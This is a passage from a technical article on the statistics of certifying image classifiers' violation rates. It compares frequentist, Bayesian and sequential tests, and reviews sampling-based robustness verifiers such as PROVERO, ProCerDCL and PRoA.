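Many statisticians nevertheless prefer Wilson to Clopper-Pearson. Agresti and Coull argue that most users take a confidence level to mean average performance over many problems, not a guarantee for the worst case. With 100 draws, the 95% Wilson interval covers the true rate 95.1% of the time, averaged over all rates from 0 to 100%. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval covers it 96.5% of the time and is wider than it needs to be. Brown and colleagues call Clopper-Pearson "wastefully conservative" unless the user insists on guaranteed coverage.

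This argument is good for opinion polls but much weaker for safety tests, because the average gives every rate the same weight. Rates below 1%, which are the ones that matter to someone certifying a classifier, make up only 1% of that average. There is also hardly any waste at the threshold. A classifier with a violation rate of 0.1% has a 4.996% chance of showing no violations in 2,995 draws, which is almost exactly the error probability the test allows.

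### What the tools do

The software's developers often choose the formula. Budde and colleagues surveyed the default methods of eleven statistical model checkers. Of the eight tools that estimate a probability from a fixed number of runs, five used a sound method, and three of those used the inefficient Okamoto bound. Of the other three, PRISM used Student's t-distribution and FIG used the Wilson interval without a correction.

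Ten tools let the user specify a precision and then determined the number of runs automatically. Only two of them, Plasma Lab and SBIP, used a sound method, and both used the Okamoto bound. UPPAAL SMC recomputes a Clopper-Pearson interval after every run and stops when the interval is narrow enough, which loses the guarantee the interval has when the number of runs is fixed in advance.

The default in the team's own tool, MODES, also changed. Version 3.1.273, which they used in their experiments, estimated probabilities with the Wilson interval plus a "continuity correction", which widens it. Version 3.1.281 uses Clopper-Pearson. If the user specifies a precision, MODES calculates the number of runs beforehand from the worst case, so the results don't affect when it stops.

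In 2024, Meggendorfer and colleagues listed the corrected Wilson interval among the sound methods. Budde and colleagues, a group that includes all three 2024 authors, now class it as unsound because its coverage falls slightly short at high confidence levels when p is close to 0 or 1. A buyer who receives a certificate should therefore ask which formula and which version of the tool produced it.

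### What the 95% refers to

Suppose that vendors submit 1,000 classifiers, each with a violation rate of 0.11%, and the tester checks each one on 2,995 draws. About 37 of them pass by luck and receive a certificate for a rate of at most 0.1%. All of these certificates are false, but the procedure still stays within its guaranteed error rate because it gave a wrong verdict for only 3.7% of the classifiers.

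If all the vendors instead submit classifiers with a violation rate of 0.01%, about 741 pass and every certificate is true. The share of true certificates therefore depends on what the vendors submit, which the Clopper-Pearson formula does not take into account. The 95% confidence level describes the procedure and is not the probability that a particular certificate is true.

The usual objection to the frequentist guarantee is that it doesn't answer the buyer's question, which is how likely this one classifier is to be good enough given its test result. The guarantee also can't take account of other evidence, such as the classifier's record in a similar job. Its advantage is that it assumes nothing about the vendors, so being too optimistic about them can't weaken it.

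### Starting from a prior

A Bayesian analysis answers the buyer's question directly. The tester expresses what is known about p before the test as a probability distribution, the *prior*, and updates it with the results to get the *posterior*. A beta prior makes the arithmetic easy. If its parameters are a and b, and k of n draws are violations, the posterior is a beta distribution with parameters a + k and b + n − k.

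The uniform prior (a = b = 1) treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n clean draws, the posterior probability that the rate exceeds θ is (1 − θ)ⁿ⁺¹. For θ = 0.1%, this probability drops below 5% after 2,994 draws, one fewer than Clopper-Pearson requires. If the prior is right, the tester can then say that this classifier meets the threshold with 95% probability.

But the uniform prior is an odd description of a commercial classifier. It gives the classifier an even chance of changing its label on more than half of the rotations, and only one chance in a thousand of meeting the threshold. Other priors give different answers:

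- The Jeffreys prior, with a = b = 1/2, favours rates near 0 and 100%. It needs about 1,920 clean draws.
- A prior with a = 1 and b = 999 has an average rate of 0.1%. It needs 1,996, because compared with the uniform prior it counts as 998 clean draws that nobody made.

Neither of the smaller samples provides the frequentist guarantee. A classifier with a violation rate just above 0.1% would pass the test based on the Jeffreys prior about 15% of the time. Brown and colleagues, who recommend the Jeffreys interval for small samples, found the same weakness for rates near zero. Their modified interval uses the Clopper-Pearson upper limit when a sample contains no violations.

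The usual objection to Bayesian bounds is that someone has to justify the prior. Meggendorfer and colleagues avoid these bounds for this reason, though they accept them where a prior is known. A tester with black-box access to a new vision service has little to base a prior on, and a vendor has an interest in choosing a favourable one.

### Assuming only part of a prior

Conservative Bayesian inference is a compromise developed for safety-critical software. The assessor states only beliefs that strong evidence supports. Many priors are consistent with these beliefs, and the method reports the least favourable result that any of them gives. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derive the general solution to one such problem that often arises in software assessments.

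Suppose the assessor will say only that there is a 50% chance that the violation rate is at most 0.01%. For the claim that the rate is at most 0.1%, the least favourable prior puts half its weight at exactly 0.01%, the highest rate that the statement allows for that half. It puts the other half just above 0.1%, where a classifier that misses the threshold has the best chance of surviving the test. After n clean draws, the odds in favour of the claim are

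(0.9999/0.999)ⁿ to 1.

An assessor who starts with even odds between violation rates of 0.01% and 0.1% reaches 95% confidence in the lower rate after 3,270 draws without a violation. One who starts with 90% confidence in the lower rate needs 830 draws, and one who starts with 10% needs 5,710. An assessor who doesn't commit to a prior cannot reach 95% with any number of draws, because the prior could put all its probability just above 0.1%, and clean draws would then never shift any of it below that rate.

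The least favourable prior also depends on the question. Salako and Muhammad ask how likely the software is to handle the next m inputs without a failure. With the same 50% statement and 3,270 clean draws, their solution gives at least an 84% probability of no failure in the next 1,000 draws. The second half of the prior's weight now lies at about 0.044%. A classifier with that rate has a 24% chance of passing the test and, if it passes, a 36% chance of failing in the next 1,000 draws, whereas one with a rate above 0.1% would probably have failed during the test. The prior that was worst for the first claim would give an overly optimistic 88% here. Salako and Muhammad therefore describe the method's conservatism as "relative, not absolute".

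Cautious methods can also require much more testing. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) compares how many miles self-driving cars would need to drive under several methods. The goal is to show with 95% confidence that the rate of fatal events is at most 8.72 per billion miles, after 43 such events on the road. Under the paper's assumed prior beliefs, conservative Bayesian inference requires 10 to 20 times more miles than classical testing or Bayesian inference with a uniform or Jeffreys prior.

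Even with a cautious prior, the bound can be wrong if the test outcomes are not independent. Salako and Muhammad's solution, like the Clopper-Pearson bound, assumes independence, and they report that even small departures from it can change the results significantly. Outcomes are independent by design if the tester draws rotation angles with a good random number generator, but not if the tester takes consecutive frames from a car's camera, because neighbouring frames show almost the same scene and the classifier tends to fail on them together.

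## Sequential tests that stop early

A fixed plan lets the tester stop early to reject a classifier but not to accept one, since later draws may contain more violations. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which Younes and Simmons brought into statistical model checking, allows the tester to stop early to accept or reject.

### Wald's test

The tester chooses two violation rates, one on either side of the threshold. For a threshold of 0.1%, these could be an acceptable rate p₀ of 0.05% and an unacceptable rate p₁ of 0.15%. The range between them is called the indifference region. The tester also sets α, the chance of rejecting a classifier whose rate is p₀, and β, the chance of accepting one whose rate is p₁. In this example, both are 5%.

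The tester then keeps a running total called the log-likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the results are under the two rates. It starts at 0 and changes after every query:

- A violation adds ln(p₁/p₀) = 1.0986.
- A clean query adds ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) = −0.001001.

Testing continues until the total reaches one of two boundaries:

- Accept at ln(β/(1 − α)) = −2.944 or below.
- Reject at ln((1 − β)/α) = 2.944 or above.

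At the lower boundary, the results are 19 times as probable under a rate of 0.05% as under 0.15%.

If there are no violations, the total reaches the lower boundary after 2,942 queries. Each violation cancels the effect of 1,098 clean queries, so it adds about 1,100 to the number needed to reach that boundary. Rejection takes at least three violations, and three are enough only if they all occur within the first 354 queries.

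The average length of the test depends on the true rate.

| True violation rate | Chance of acceptance | Average number of queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2,942 |
| 0.01% | over 99.9% | about 3,300 |
| 0.05% | 96.5% | about 6,000 |
| 0.1% | 40% | about 8,500 |
| 0.15% | 5.1% | about 4,700 |
| 1% | practically 0% | about 330 |

If VGG-16 changes its label on 9% of a photograph's rotations, Wald's test would end after about 33 queries. A fixed sample with the same two error limits needs about 10,500 queries and allows up to nine violations. Wald's test needs fewer queries on average at every rate in the table, but a single run has no maximum length.

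A tester who only wanted to rule out a rate of 0.15% could make a fixed 1,996 draws and pass the classifier only if none were violations. That plan would fail 63% of classifiers whose rate is an acceptable 0.05%. The extra queries in Wald's test reduce the risk that a vendor's good classifier fails.

The 5.1% in the table slightly exceeds the 5% limit because Wald's boundaries are approximations. Moving the lower boundary to ln β = −2.996 guarantees that the limit is met, but requires 51 more clean queries.

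The test's error guarantees don't cover violation rates inside the indifference region. A classifier with a rate of exactly 0.1% passes in about 40% of runs. An acceptance therefore rules out rates of 0.15% or more, but not a rate of 0.12%. Budde and colleagues call the test sound only if the user treats the region as the margin of error. Halving the region's width doubles the number of clean queries needed and roughly quadruples the test's average length when the rate is 0.1%.

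### SOCRATES: one test for many networks

*Neural State Classification for Hybrid Systems* (Phan, Paoletti and colleagues, 2018) used sequential tests to certify the accuracy of neural networks that predict whether a physical system will reach an unsafe state. SOCRATES, the platform by Pham and colleagues, applied Wald's test to neural-network properties more generally. The user writes the property as a condition on the input and a condition on the output. SOCRATES draws random inputs, discards those that fail the input condition, and runs Wald's test on the rest. It needs only the network's inputs and outputs, so it could test image classifiers, text classifiers, collision-avoidance networks and credit-scoring networks.

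Pham and colleagues required the property to hold with probability 90%, 95% or 99%, so the violation thresholds were 10%, 5% and 1%. The indifference region extended half a percentage point on either side of the threshold, and both error limits were 5%. With these settings, a network without violations passes after 265, 280 or 292 queries. The strictest threshold requires only 27 more queries than the loosest because the region keeps the same width. This helps explain why all 2,494 tasks took between 41 and 44 minutes at each setting.

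The engine accepted 2,368 tasks at the 90% requirement and 2,280 at 99%. An optimisation routine searched the same tasks and found violations in 1,002 of them, according to the results table (the text gives 992). At least 788 of the tasks accepted at 99% had a known violation. The overlap was largest for CIFAR-10 pictures where each pixel value could change by up to a tenth of its full range. The search found violations in 281 of these 283 tasks, yet Wald's test accepted 223 at the 99% requirement. Both results can be right because the test estimates how common violations are among random changes, while the search looks for a single violation.

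The collision-avoidance network that passed after 300 inputs is a milder case. With that test's settings, a run with no violations ends after 280 inputs and a run with one violation ends after 300, so testing on random inputs had probably revealed a violation before the optimiser found one.

Pham and colleagues suggest moving the required probability closer to 100% for more confidence. With their indifference region, the required probability cannot reach 99.5%, because the acceptable violation rate would then be zero and a single violation would force a rejection. A violation-rate threshold of 0.1% needs a region about a tenth as wide, which raises the number of clean queries needed from 292 to 2,942.

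### Why an ordinary bound fails under rechecking

A tester might try to get the same saving by recomputing the Clopper-Pearson upper bound after every query and stopping once it falls to 0.1%. A classifier that fails the plan with 2,995 draws can then still pass after 4,742 draws with one violation, after 6,294 with two, and so on. The table shows how these extra chances increase the probability of passing for a classifier whose true violation rate is just above 0.1%.

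| Tester gives up after | Chance of a false acceptance |
|---|---|
| 2,995 queries | 5.0% |
| 4,742 queries | 7.6% |
| 6,294 queries | 9.4% |
| about 10,500 queries | 12.8% |
| about 17,000 queries | 16.1% |

Each bound in this procedure is a correct 95% bound if its sample size is fixed in advance. The error comes from choosing the sample size after seeing the results, which statisticians call *optional stopping*.

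Collecting more data does not fix the problem with checking an ordinary confidence interval repeatedly. The interval's margin on the violation count grows in proportion to the square root of the sample size n, but by the law of the iterated logarithm, the largest chance deviations grow slightly faster, by a factor of about √(ln ln n). Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, use this to prove that repeated ordinary intervals can be certain to exclude the true rate at some point. They study systems in which a controller chooses among actions with random outcomes. Six of the seven earlier methods they discuss reuse the full allowed error probability at every check, which invalidates their proofs of correctness.

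UPPAAL SMC stops sampling when the confidence interval is narrow enough. The stopping point still depends on the results, even though the tester isn't waiting for a favourable answer, because a Clopper-Pearson interval is narrower when the observed rate is near 0 or 100%. A run that happens to have fewer violations than expected therefore tends to stop early. Budde and colleagues calculated the coverage of this procedure for a margin of five percentage points at 90% confidence, and found that it falls below 90% for some violation rates. This makes the procedure unsound, although the shortfall is much smaller than the errors in the table above.

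### Planning the looks in advance

The simplest remedy is to choose the sample size beforehand and compute the bound once. But a tester who guesses the size badly either wastes queries or ends with neither an answer nor any error budget left for more tests.

Jegourel, Sun and Dong (2017), in *Sequential schemes for frequentist estimation of properties in statistical model checking*, choose the sample size in two stages and divide the allowed error probability δ between them. The first stage uses δ′ to find a rough interval for the rate. The second uses the remaining δ − δ′ to compute the sample size for whichever rate in that interval needs the most samples. To estimate a rate of 2% to within one percentage point at 95% confidence, their method took 2,064 runs on average, compared with 18,445 for the Okamoto bound. At a rate of 50%, it did not reduce the number of runs. The largest reduction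 was for a computer cluster with a failure probability of 0.052%, where estimating the probability to within 0.01 percentage points took 462,077 runs instead of 184 million.

Budde and colleagues list this as a sound two-step method. However, the printed algorithm recomputes the rough interval after every run, while the guarantee for that interval assumes a sample size fixed in advance. The proof therefore covers a version that computes the rough interval once. In 200 trials per setting at 95% confidence, the printed version's estimates were within the margin at least 99% of the time, so the flaw may matter little in practice.

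*Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2019) uses the same scheme and also recomputes the interval after every sample. The weights of a Bayesian network are random, so each sample is an ordinary network drawn from the distribution of weights. A verifier then checks whether any picture in a given set changes that network's label. This check can be slow, so stopping early is more valuable than when each sample takes only a single query.

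Another fix is to keep the repeated looks but make each one stricter. In Frey's method, the tester calculates in advance a reduced error probability that gives the desired overall confidence when applied at every look. Budde and colleagues report that the calculation becomes very hard at sample sizes of only 100 to 1,000. Jegourel and colleagues could not complete it for any margin below ten percentage points.

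An easier method is to divide the allowed error probability among planned checkpoints. If the error probabilities at ten checkpoints add up to 5%, the chance of an error at one or more of them is at most 5%, even though the checks share data. With equal shares, each check is allowed 0.5%, and the tester needs 5,296 clean queries for a bound of 0.1%, compared with 2,995 for a single check at 5%. With a hundred checkpoints, the number rises to 7,598.

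Unequal shares can require fewer queries. In *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, Voráček (2024) doubles the sample between checks and gives the kth check a share of δ/(k(k + 1)). These shares never add up to more than δ, however long the test runs. If the first check uses half the budget, the tester can accept after 3,688 clean queries. The next check comes at 7,376, so a tester who would have enough evidence at 5,000 must still wait until then.

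But the budget δ must not shrink too fast. Suppose the tester checks every 1,000 queries and halves δ each time. The width of the interval depends on ln(1/δ)/n, and each halving adds a constant to ln(1/δ). Then ln(1/δ) grows at the same rate as n, so the interval stops narrowing. Kueffner and colleagues prove that no amount of sampling gives a precise estimate under such a schedule.

### Confidence sequences

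A *confidence sequence* gives an interval after every query, and with probability at least 1 − δ all of these intervals contain the true rate. The tester can then stop at any time and for any reason, including that the result looks good.

Many confidence sequences rest on a bet. A gambler starts with $1 and bets on whether each query will be a violation, at odds that are fair if the true rate is θ. For this the gambler predicts a lower rate, r. A violation multiplies the gambler's wealth by r/θ, and a clean query multiplies it by (1 − r)/(1 − θ). If the true rate is θ, the expected factor is

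θ · r/θ + (1 − θ) · (1 − r)/(1 − θ) = r + (1 − r) = 1,

so the game is fair. If the true rate is higher than θ, the gambler loses on average. Ville's inequality limits how often such a gambler gets rich. If M_n is the wealth after n queries, then

Pr[M_n ≥ 1/δ for some n] ≤ δ.

To see why, let δ be 5% and suppose the gambler quits on reaching $20. Choosing when to quit can't turn a fair or losing game into a winning one, so the expected wealth never exceeds the starting $1. Wealth can't be negative, so if the probability of reaching $20 were above 5%, the expected wealth would exceed 0.05 × $20 = $1. The 5% limit applies to the whole game, so checking the wealth after every query doesn't raise it.

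A tester can therefore accept the classifier as soon as the wealth reaches $20. With θ = 0.1% and r = 0.02%, a clean query multiplies the wealth by 1.0008 and a violation divides it by five. Acceptance takes 3,743 clean queries if there are no violations, and each violation adds about 2,000 more. With r = 0, acceptance takes only 2,995 clean queries, but the first violation reduces the wealth to zero, so this bet is the same as the fixed plan that allows no violations.

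To get a full interval, the tester runs a separate bet against every possible rate and excludes each rate whose bet has reached $20. The gambler may use earlier results to revise the prediction r, but must set it before each query. Wald's test keeps the prediction fixed, and its running total is the logarithm of the wealth of a gambler who predicts 0.15% at odds that are fair for 0.05%.

The table compares how many samples each test needs to establish a bound of 0.1% on the violation rate at 95% confidence. The test in the last row divides its initial stake among all possible violation rates, weighted by the Jeffreys prior. Li and colleagues also use this mixture.

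| Procedure | Queries, no violations | Queries, one violation |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed plan that allows none | 2,995 | fails |
| Doubling checkpoints | 3,688 | 7,376 |
| Ten checkpoints, equal shares | 5,296 | about 7,430 |
| Bet on a rate of 0.02% | 3,743 | about 5,750 |
| Bet spread over all rates | about 8,060 | about 11,350 |

The spread bet needs many draws here because it places most of its stake on rates far above 0.1%. But its wealth eventually grows for any classifier whose rate is below the threshold. A gambler who always predicts 0.02% makes no progress on average if the true rate is 0.05%, so acceptance could take very long. In Li and colleagues' comparison, the spread bet took 9% to 14% fewer draws than Clopper-Pearson bounds with a correction for every check.

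Voráček applied confidence sequences to image classifiers that use *randomized smoothing*. Such a classifier labels many copies of a picture, each with random noise added, and outputs the most common label. If that label is common enough, a theorem guarantees that no change to the picture below a certain size alters the output. The certificate therefore means that the smoothed classifier has no violations below that size, but it has its own allowed chance of error because the label's probability is estimated. The standard procedure, from *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019), fixes the sample size in advance and abstains if the lower bound on the label's probability is below one half.

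The usual sample is 100,000 noisy copies per picture, with an allowed error probability of 0.1%. Voráček points out that ten copies may already show that a picture cannot be certified, so the other 99,990 are wasted. In other cases 100,000 are too few, and the tester cannot continue because the test has used up the allowed error probability. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) had reduced the waste by sampling in planned stages, each much larger than the one before, and dividing the allowed error probability among them. Confidence sequences let the tester stop as soon as there is enough evidence for a picture. Voráček proves that, up to a constant factor, no adaptive method can do this with fewer copies.

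### Forced and inconclusive verdicts

Wald's test always ends in "accept" or "reject". A three-answer test, built on a sound interval, can also return "inconclusive" if the interval contains the threshold. A "yes" from this test rules out every rate above 0.1%, whereas an "accept" from Wald's test does not rule out rates up to 0.15%.

The drawback is that some classifiers never get a verdict. If the true rate is exactly 0.1%, Wald's test reaches one after about 8,500 queries on average, while a three-answer test will usually run until the budget runs out. Li and colleagues found that, in the version of their tool that runs a series of tests, forcing a verdict took 20% to 30% more draws than allowing an inconclusive result, because the tool had to reserve part of its budget for a final decision.

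A test that always returned "inconclusive" would never be wrong, so a buyer should also ask how often the test passes a classifier whose violation rate is well below the threshold.

The buyer also needs a rule for what follows an inconclusive result. Treating it as a pass loses the guarantee, while treating it as a failure keeps the guarantee but rejects some good classifiers because of unlucky draws. Letting the vendor start again with a new sample and budget reintroduces optional stopping. A classifier with a violation rate just above 0.1% has a 5% chance of completing 2,995 draws without a violation, but a 14% chance of doing so at least once in three attempts. With a confidence sequence, the vendor can pay for more queries and the tester can resume the same test, still counting the violations already found.

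## Sampling-based verifiers tested on image classifiers

Several research teams have built these statistical tests into tools and run them on real networks. In 2020, Baluta and colleagues tested their tool, PROVERO, on 38 image classifiers. Most of these experiments test whether a picture keeps its label when random noise of a limited size is added. Each sample is a noisy copy of one picture, so each verdict applies only to that picture and the range of noise tested.

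### PROVERO: a chain of separate tests

PROVERO runs a sequence of tests, starting with the one that needs the fewest samples. For networks trained on ImageNet, Baluta and colleagues used a threshold θ of 0.1%, a margin of 0.1% and an error budget of 1%. With these settings, the first test only has to distinguish a violation rate of 0.2% (threshold plus margin) from one of 100%, so 16 samples are enough. If the observed rate is above a cut-off, PROVERO returns "No" and stops. Otherwise it compares 0.2% with 50.1%, then with 25.2%, and so on, roughly halving the distance each time. The tenth test takes about 52,000 samples. If none of the ten returns "No", a final test compares 0.1% with 0.2% on about 100,000 samples and determines the result.

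To tell a rate a from a higher rate b, a test needs

N = (√(3a) + √(2b))² ln(1/δ′) / (b − a)²

draws, where δ′ is the error probability allowed for that test. The formula comes from Chernoff bounds, which limit how far an observed rate is likely to stray from the true one. PROVERO divides its 1% budget equally among about 13 possible tests. By the union bound, these separate chances of error add up to at most 1% for the whole chain.

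The chain saves the most draws when the classifier's violation rate is far above the threshold. With a threshold of 10% and a margin of 0.1%, it returns "No" after 4,246 draws for a classifier with a violation rate of 30%. Estimating the rate to the same precision would take 55 million draws by the formula that Baluta and colleagues use as their baseline.

PROVERO can also accept early, using tests that compare the threshold with lower rates, but it runs these tests only if the threshold is larger than the margin. No reported experiment met this condition, so PROVERO could return "Yes" only after the final test.

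For MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits, the threshold was 0.01% and the margin 0.1%. A "Yes" therefore rules out only rates above their sum, 0.11%, which is eleven times the threshold. The final test accepts up to ten violations in about 29,600 draws, an observed rate more than three times the threshold. A check took 80,424 draws on average, with a median of 83,121. A run through the whole chain takes exactly the median number of draws, so most runs must have gone to the end. A fixed plan needs 46,050 draws without a violation to bound the rate at the threshold itself with 99% confidence, though a single violation would end it.

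The printed formulas also make PROVERO reject some good classifiers too often. In the first test of the ImageNet example, a single violation in 16 draws produces a "No". A classifier with a violation rate of exactly 0.1% should pass at least 99% of the time, but it has a 1.6% chance of at least one violation in those draws, so this test alone exceeds the 1% error budget for the whole chain of tests. This happens because the paper applies the Chernoff bound for overestimated rates to deviations larger than the true rate, where the bound no longer holds. The bound used for "Yes" verdicts does not have this problem.

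### What PROVERO found on 38 networks

Thirty-three of the networks were trained on MNIST and had up to about 90,000 neurons. The other five, including VGG-16 and Inception-v3, were trained on ImageNet and had 15 to 50 million neurons. Testing several noise sizes per picture gave 36,971 cases. PROVERO failed to reach a verdict in fewer than 5% of the MNIST cases and fewer than 2% of the ImageNet cases. These failures are hard to explain because the printed formulas leave no gap between the cut-offs for "Yes" and "No".

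Baluta and colleagues used extremely faint noise on the ImageNet pictures, limiting its Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of all squared changes) to 14/255. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is an average of at most about 0.04 of a brightness level for each of the 150,528 values in a picture 224 pixels wide, so rounding to whole levels would erase most of the noise.

On the same MNIST networks, Baluta and colleagues ran ERAN, a verifier that uses the weights to prove that there are no violations. When the noise could change each pixel by more than 5% of its range, ERAN was inconclusive for over half of the images. PROVERO reached a verdict in more than 95% of those cases, and it returned "Yes" wherever ERAN had found a proof. ERAN also timed out on all five ImageNet networks. The comparison shows that sampling can handle large networks, but PROVERO had the easier task, because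 its "Yes" allows one violation in about 900 draws, while ERAN has to rule out every violation.

For VGG-16 the paper gives two average sample counts, 657,885 and 737,297. Neither can be the count for a single check, because a full run at those settings takes about 177,000 draws. The smaller figure looks like a total over the four noise sizes, or about 164,000 draws per check, and the larger one seems to add the runs at a threshold of 1%. A fixed-size binomial plan that separates a violation rate of 0.1% from one of 0.2%, with both error limits at 1%, needs only about 31,700 draws. At the $0.001 per query that Pei and colleagues paid in 2017, one PROVERO check would cost about $164, more than the $95 for trying every rotation within 2 degrees. Pixel noise has too many possible values to try them all.

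### ProCerDCL: one test with three verdicts

In ProCerDCL, Li and colleagues replaced the chain with a single sequential test. The test evaluates its upper and lower confidence bounds at regular checkpoints and returns an inconclusive verdict if neither bound is decisive before the number of draws reaches a cap. The cap, which comes from PROVERO's sample-size formula, is 22,105 draws for a threshold of 1%, a margin of 0.5% and an error budget of 1%.

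The tool stays within its error budget across repeated checks by using either Clopper-Pearson bounds, with the budget split equally among checkpoints, or the confidence sequence based on a mixture over all rates.

The experiments covered 24 image tasks, each pairing a network with a dataset. The networks had between 60,000 and 80 million weights and included three vision transformers. Li and colleagues compared the tool with PROVERO by searching for the largest noise size at which a network still passes, using 50 pictures in each of four settings. Each search requires many checks at different noise sizes. The table shows the average for LeNet-5, a small network trained on MNIST.

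| Method | Draws per search |
|---|---|
| PROVERO | 375,000 |
| Chain of sequential tests, new draws for each | 266,800 |
| Chain of sequential tests, shared draws | 127,100 |
| Single test, Clopper-Pearson bounds | 102,300 |
| Single test, confidence sequence | 90,700 |

Across the four settings, PROVERO needed 3.6 to 4.2 times as many draws as the single test. For LeNet-5, about half of the saving comes from reusing draws across tests, whereas PROVERO discards each test's sample before starting the next. Dropping the chain of tests saves only another fifth. When Li and colleagues forced a version of their own tool to answer under PROVERO's looser rule for rates within the margin, PROVERO needed 2.3 to 2.4 times as many draws as that version.

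The noise size found by a search is less certain than the individual verdicts. A search can take up to 32 checks, each with a 1% error budget, so the overall confidence is only 68% to 78%. Dividing a single 1% budget among all the checks restores 99% confidence and takes about 1.5 times as many draws.

### Does compiling a network change its labels?

ProCerDCL is mainly for testing compilers, which can reorder a network's arithmetic and so change the rounding, enough to alter the label when the top scores are close. A violation here is a noisy copy of an input that the original and compiled networks label differently.

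Li and colleagues ran 840 checks with a threshold of 0.1%, on 20 pictures from each of 21 tasks, with each of two compilers, TorchInductor and TensorRT. The tool accepted 817, rejected 4 and was inconclusive on 19. The median check took 13,312 draws, each of which required running both networks. Most acceptances were easy because the networks disagreed at a rate well below the threshold, with a median across tasks of 0.041% for TorchInductor and 0.007% for TensorRT.

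A threshold of 0.01% was much harder to meet. At the same noise sizes, the tool accepted 113 of 199 pictures from four tasks. For ResNet-18, a mid-sized network trained on CIFAR-10, it accepted 1 of 50 pictures and used 2 million draws per picture. At half the noise, it accepted all 199 after about 130,000 draws each.

These checks can reveal faults that an ordinary test set misses. When Li and colleagues altered one layer's weights by 20% during compilation, only 1 of 1,000 clean test pictures got a different label, but the tool rejected 16 of 30 pictures. A real fault in TensorRT's handling of a vision transformer changed the labels of 1,942 of 10,000 clean pictures, yet the tool accepted 3 of the 30 pictures it checked and was inconclusive on 6. The three acceptances were correct, because the fault did not affect noisy copies of those pictures, so a local certificate can be true even when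 the classifier is badly faulty on other pictures.

### Rotation, blur and colour

Independent noise on every pixel is a poor model of a crooked or shaking camera. Zhang, Ruan and Fieldsend (2022), in *PRoA*, sampled rotations, shifts, changes of scale, blur and changes of colour instead. Their tool draws altered copies in batches and computes a margin that remains valid whenever the tester stops. After n draws the margin is

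ε(n) = √((0.6 ln(1 + ln n / ln 1.1) + ln(24/δ)/1.8) / n).

The tool accepts when the observed violation rate plus ε(n) is at most the threshold, and rejects when the observed rate minus ε(n) is above it. Like the Okamoto margin, ε(n) does not shrink when violations are rare. With a threshold of 5% and an error budget of one in ten billion, which Zhang and colleagues used for most of their ImageNet tests, the tool needs at least 6,900 draws to accept, while a fixed Clopper-Pearson plan can accept after 449 draws if none of them is a violation.

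PRoA also needs the probability that the network gives each label. It counts a violation whenever any of these probabilities changes by at least half the gap between the top two. Smaller changes cannot alter the top label, so when PRoA accepts a picture, its bound on the violation rate also applies to the rate of label changes. But some violations leave the top label unchanged, so a rejected picture may still keep its label in more than 95% of copies.

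On four ImageNet networks, a check took between 2,420 and 9,950 draws on average, depending on the network and the alteration. The tool accepted 41% to 54% of pictures under rotation and 6% to 30% under blur, so large networks often fail even a 5% threshold when the alterations resemble real camera faults. At a lower confidence level, the tool accepted 57.8% of pictures under rotation for one network. This is the share that passed, although the paper's text describes it as the share that fail more than 5% of the time. In a test on 500 CIFAR-10 pictures with brightness and contrast changes, 14 were still undecided after 10,000 draws.

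### Object detectors

An object detector has to find objects as well as label them. YOLO, a widely used family of detectors, proposes many boxes with labels and confidence scores. A clean-up step then deletes boxes that overlap a more confident box with the same label. *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* (Liu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) bounds the probability that noise makes an object disappear, meaning that no remaining box has the right label and overlaps the object well enough.

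Their method works in three steps:

1. It runs the network on noisy copies and builds a region that contains its raw outputs for nearly all noise.
2. A solver tries to prove that the object survives the clean-up step for every output in the region.
3. If the solver finds an output for which the object disappears, the method uses more samples to estimate how close the network comes to producing it. It then cuts the part that the network almost never reaches out of the region and tries again.

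With 37,000 samples, a successful run shows with 98% confidence that the object disappears in at most 2% of cases. Liu and colleagues compare this with two other sampling methods, which need over 11 million and over 100 million samples. But a tester can also run the whole detector, including its clean-up step, and count how often the object disappears. For one object, 194 draws without a disappearance then support the same claim, and the tester needs only the final boxes. The advantage of the 37,000 samples is that the region does not depend on the object or the property, so the solver can later check other objects and properties without new draws for the first step.

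Liu and colleagues tested eight YOLO models on 100 photographs with more than 520 objects, changing each pixel by at most one or two brightness levels. They then tried a million random perturbations. Of the detections the method certified, 98.6% to 100% turned out to be robust, depending on the model and the noise. The method failed to certify 3% to 15% of the robust detections.

### How training affects the violation rate

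The choice of training method can change the violation rate more than the choice of verifier changes the computation required. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 models trained with 13 methods on seven datasets. Some methods add random noise to the training images, while adversarial training uses altered images that an attack finds during training.

PRBench favours adversarial training, but it calculates its noise scores only over pictures that a model labels correctly without noise, and adversarial training reduces their number. The table shows both effects for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with noise of up to 3% of each pixel's range. The last column is the product of the two before it, and gives the share of all test pictures that the network labels correctly and that have a violation rate of at most 1%.

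| Training | Correct without noise | Of these, at most 1% violations | Share of all pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 89.8% | 85.2% |
| With random noise | 94.2% | 94.9% | 89.4% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 98.0% | 82.2% |
| Adversarial (KL-PGD) | 87.6% | 98.1% | 85.9% |

For a buyer who cares about all pictures and expects only mild noise, training with random noise is the best of the four training methods. With stronger noise, up to 12% of the range, PGD training does better. The PGD network gives the correct label to 80% of noisy copies, averaged over all test pictures, compared with 66% for the network trained with random noise and 45% for standard training. Under a deliberate attack, the network trained with random noise kept almost none of its correct labels, while the PGD network kept about half.

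These figures are average rates rather than certificates. They help a developer choose a training method, but a tester would still have to bound the rate for the finished model.

### Bounding the rate from the weights

A verifier with access to the weights can in principle bound the violation rate without an error budget. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) adapts branch and bound for this purpose. Its networks use ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and pass other inputs on unchanged. The method splits the problem into two branches according to the sign of one neuron's input, so that this neuron is linear in each branch. It then bounds the network's output from below and above by linear functions of the pixels. For noise with a known distribution, these functions give a lower and an upper bound on the branch's share of the total probability. The method sums the lower bounds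 and the upper bounds over all branches, and keeps splitting the branch with the widest gap until both sums lie on the same side of the threshold.

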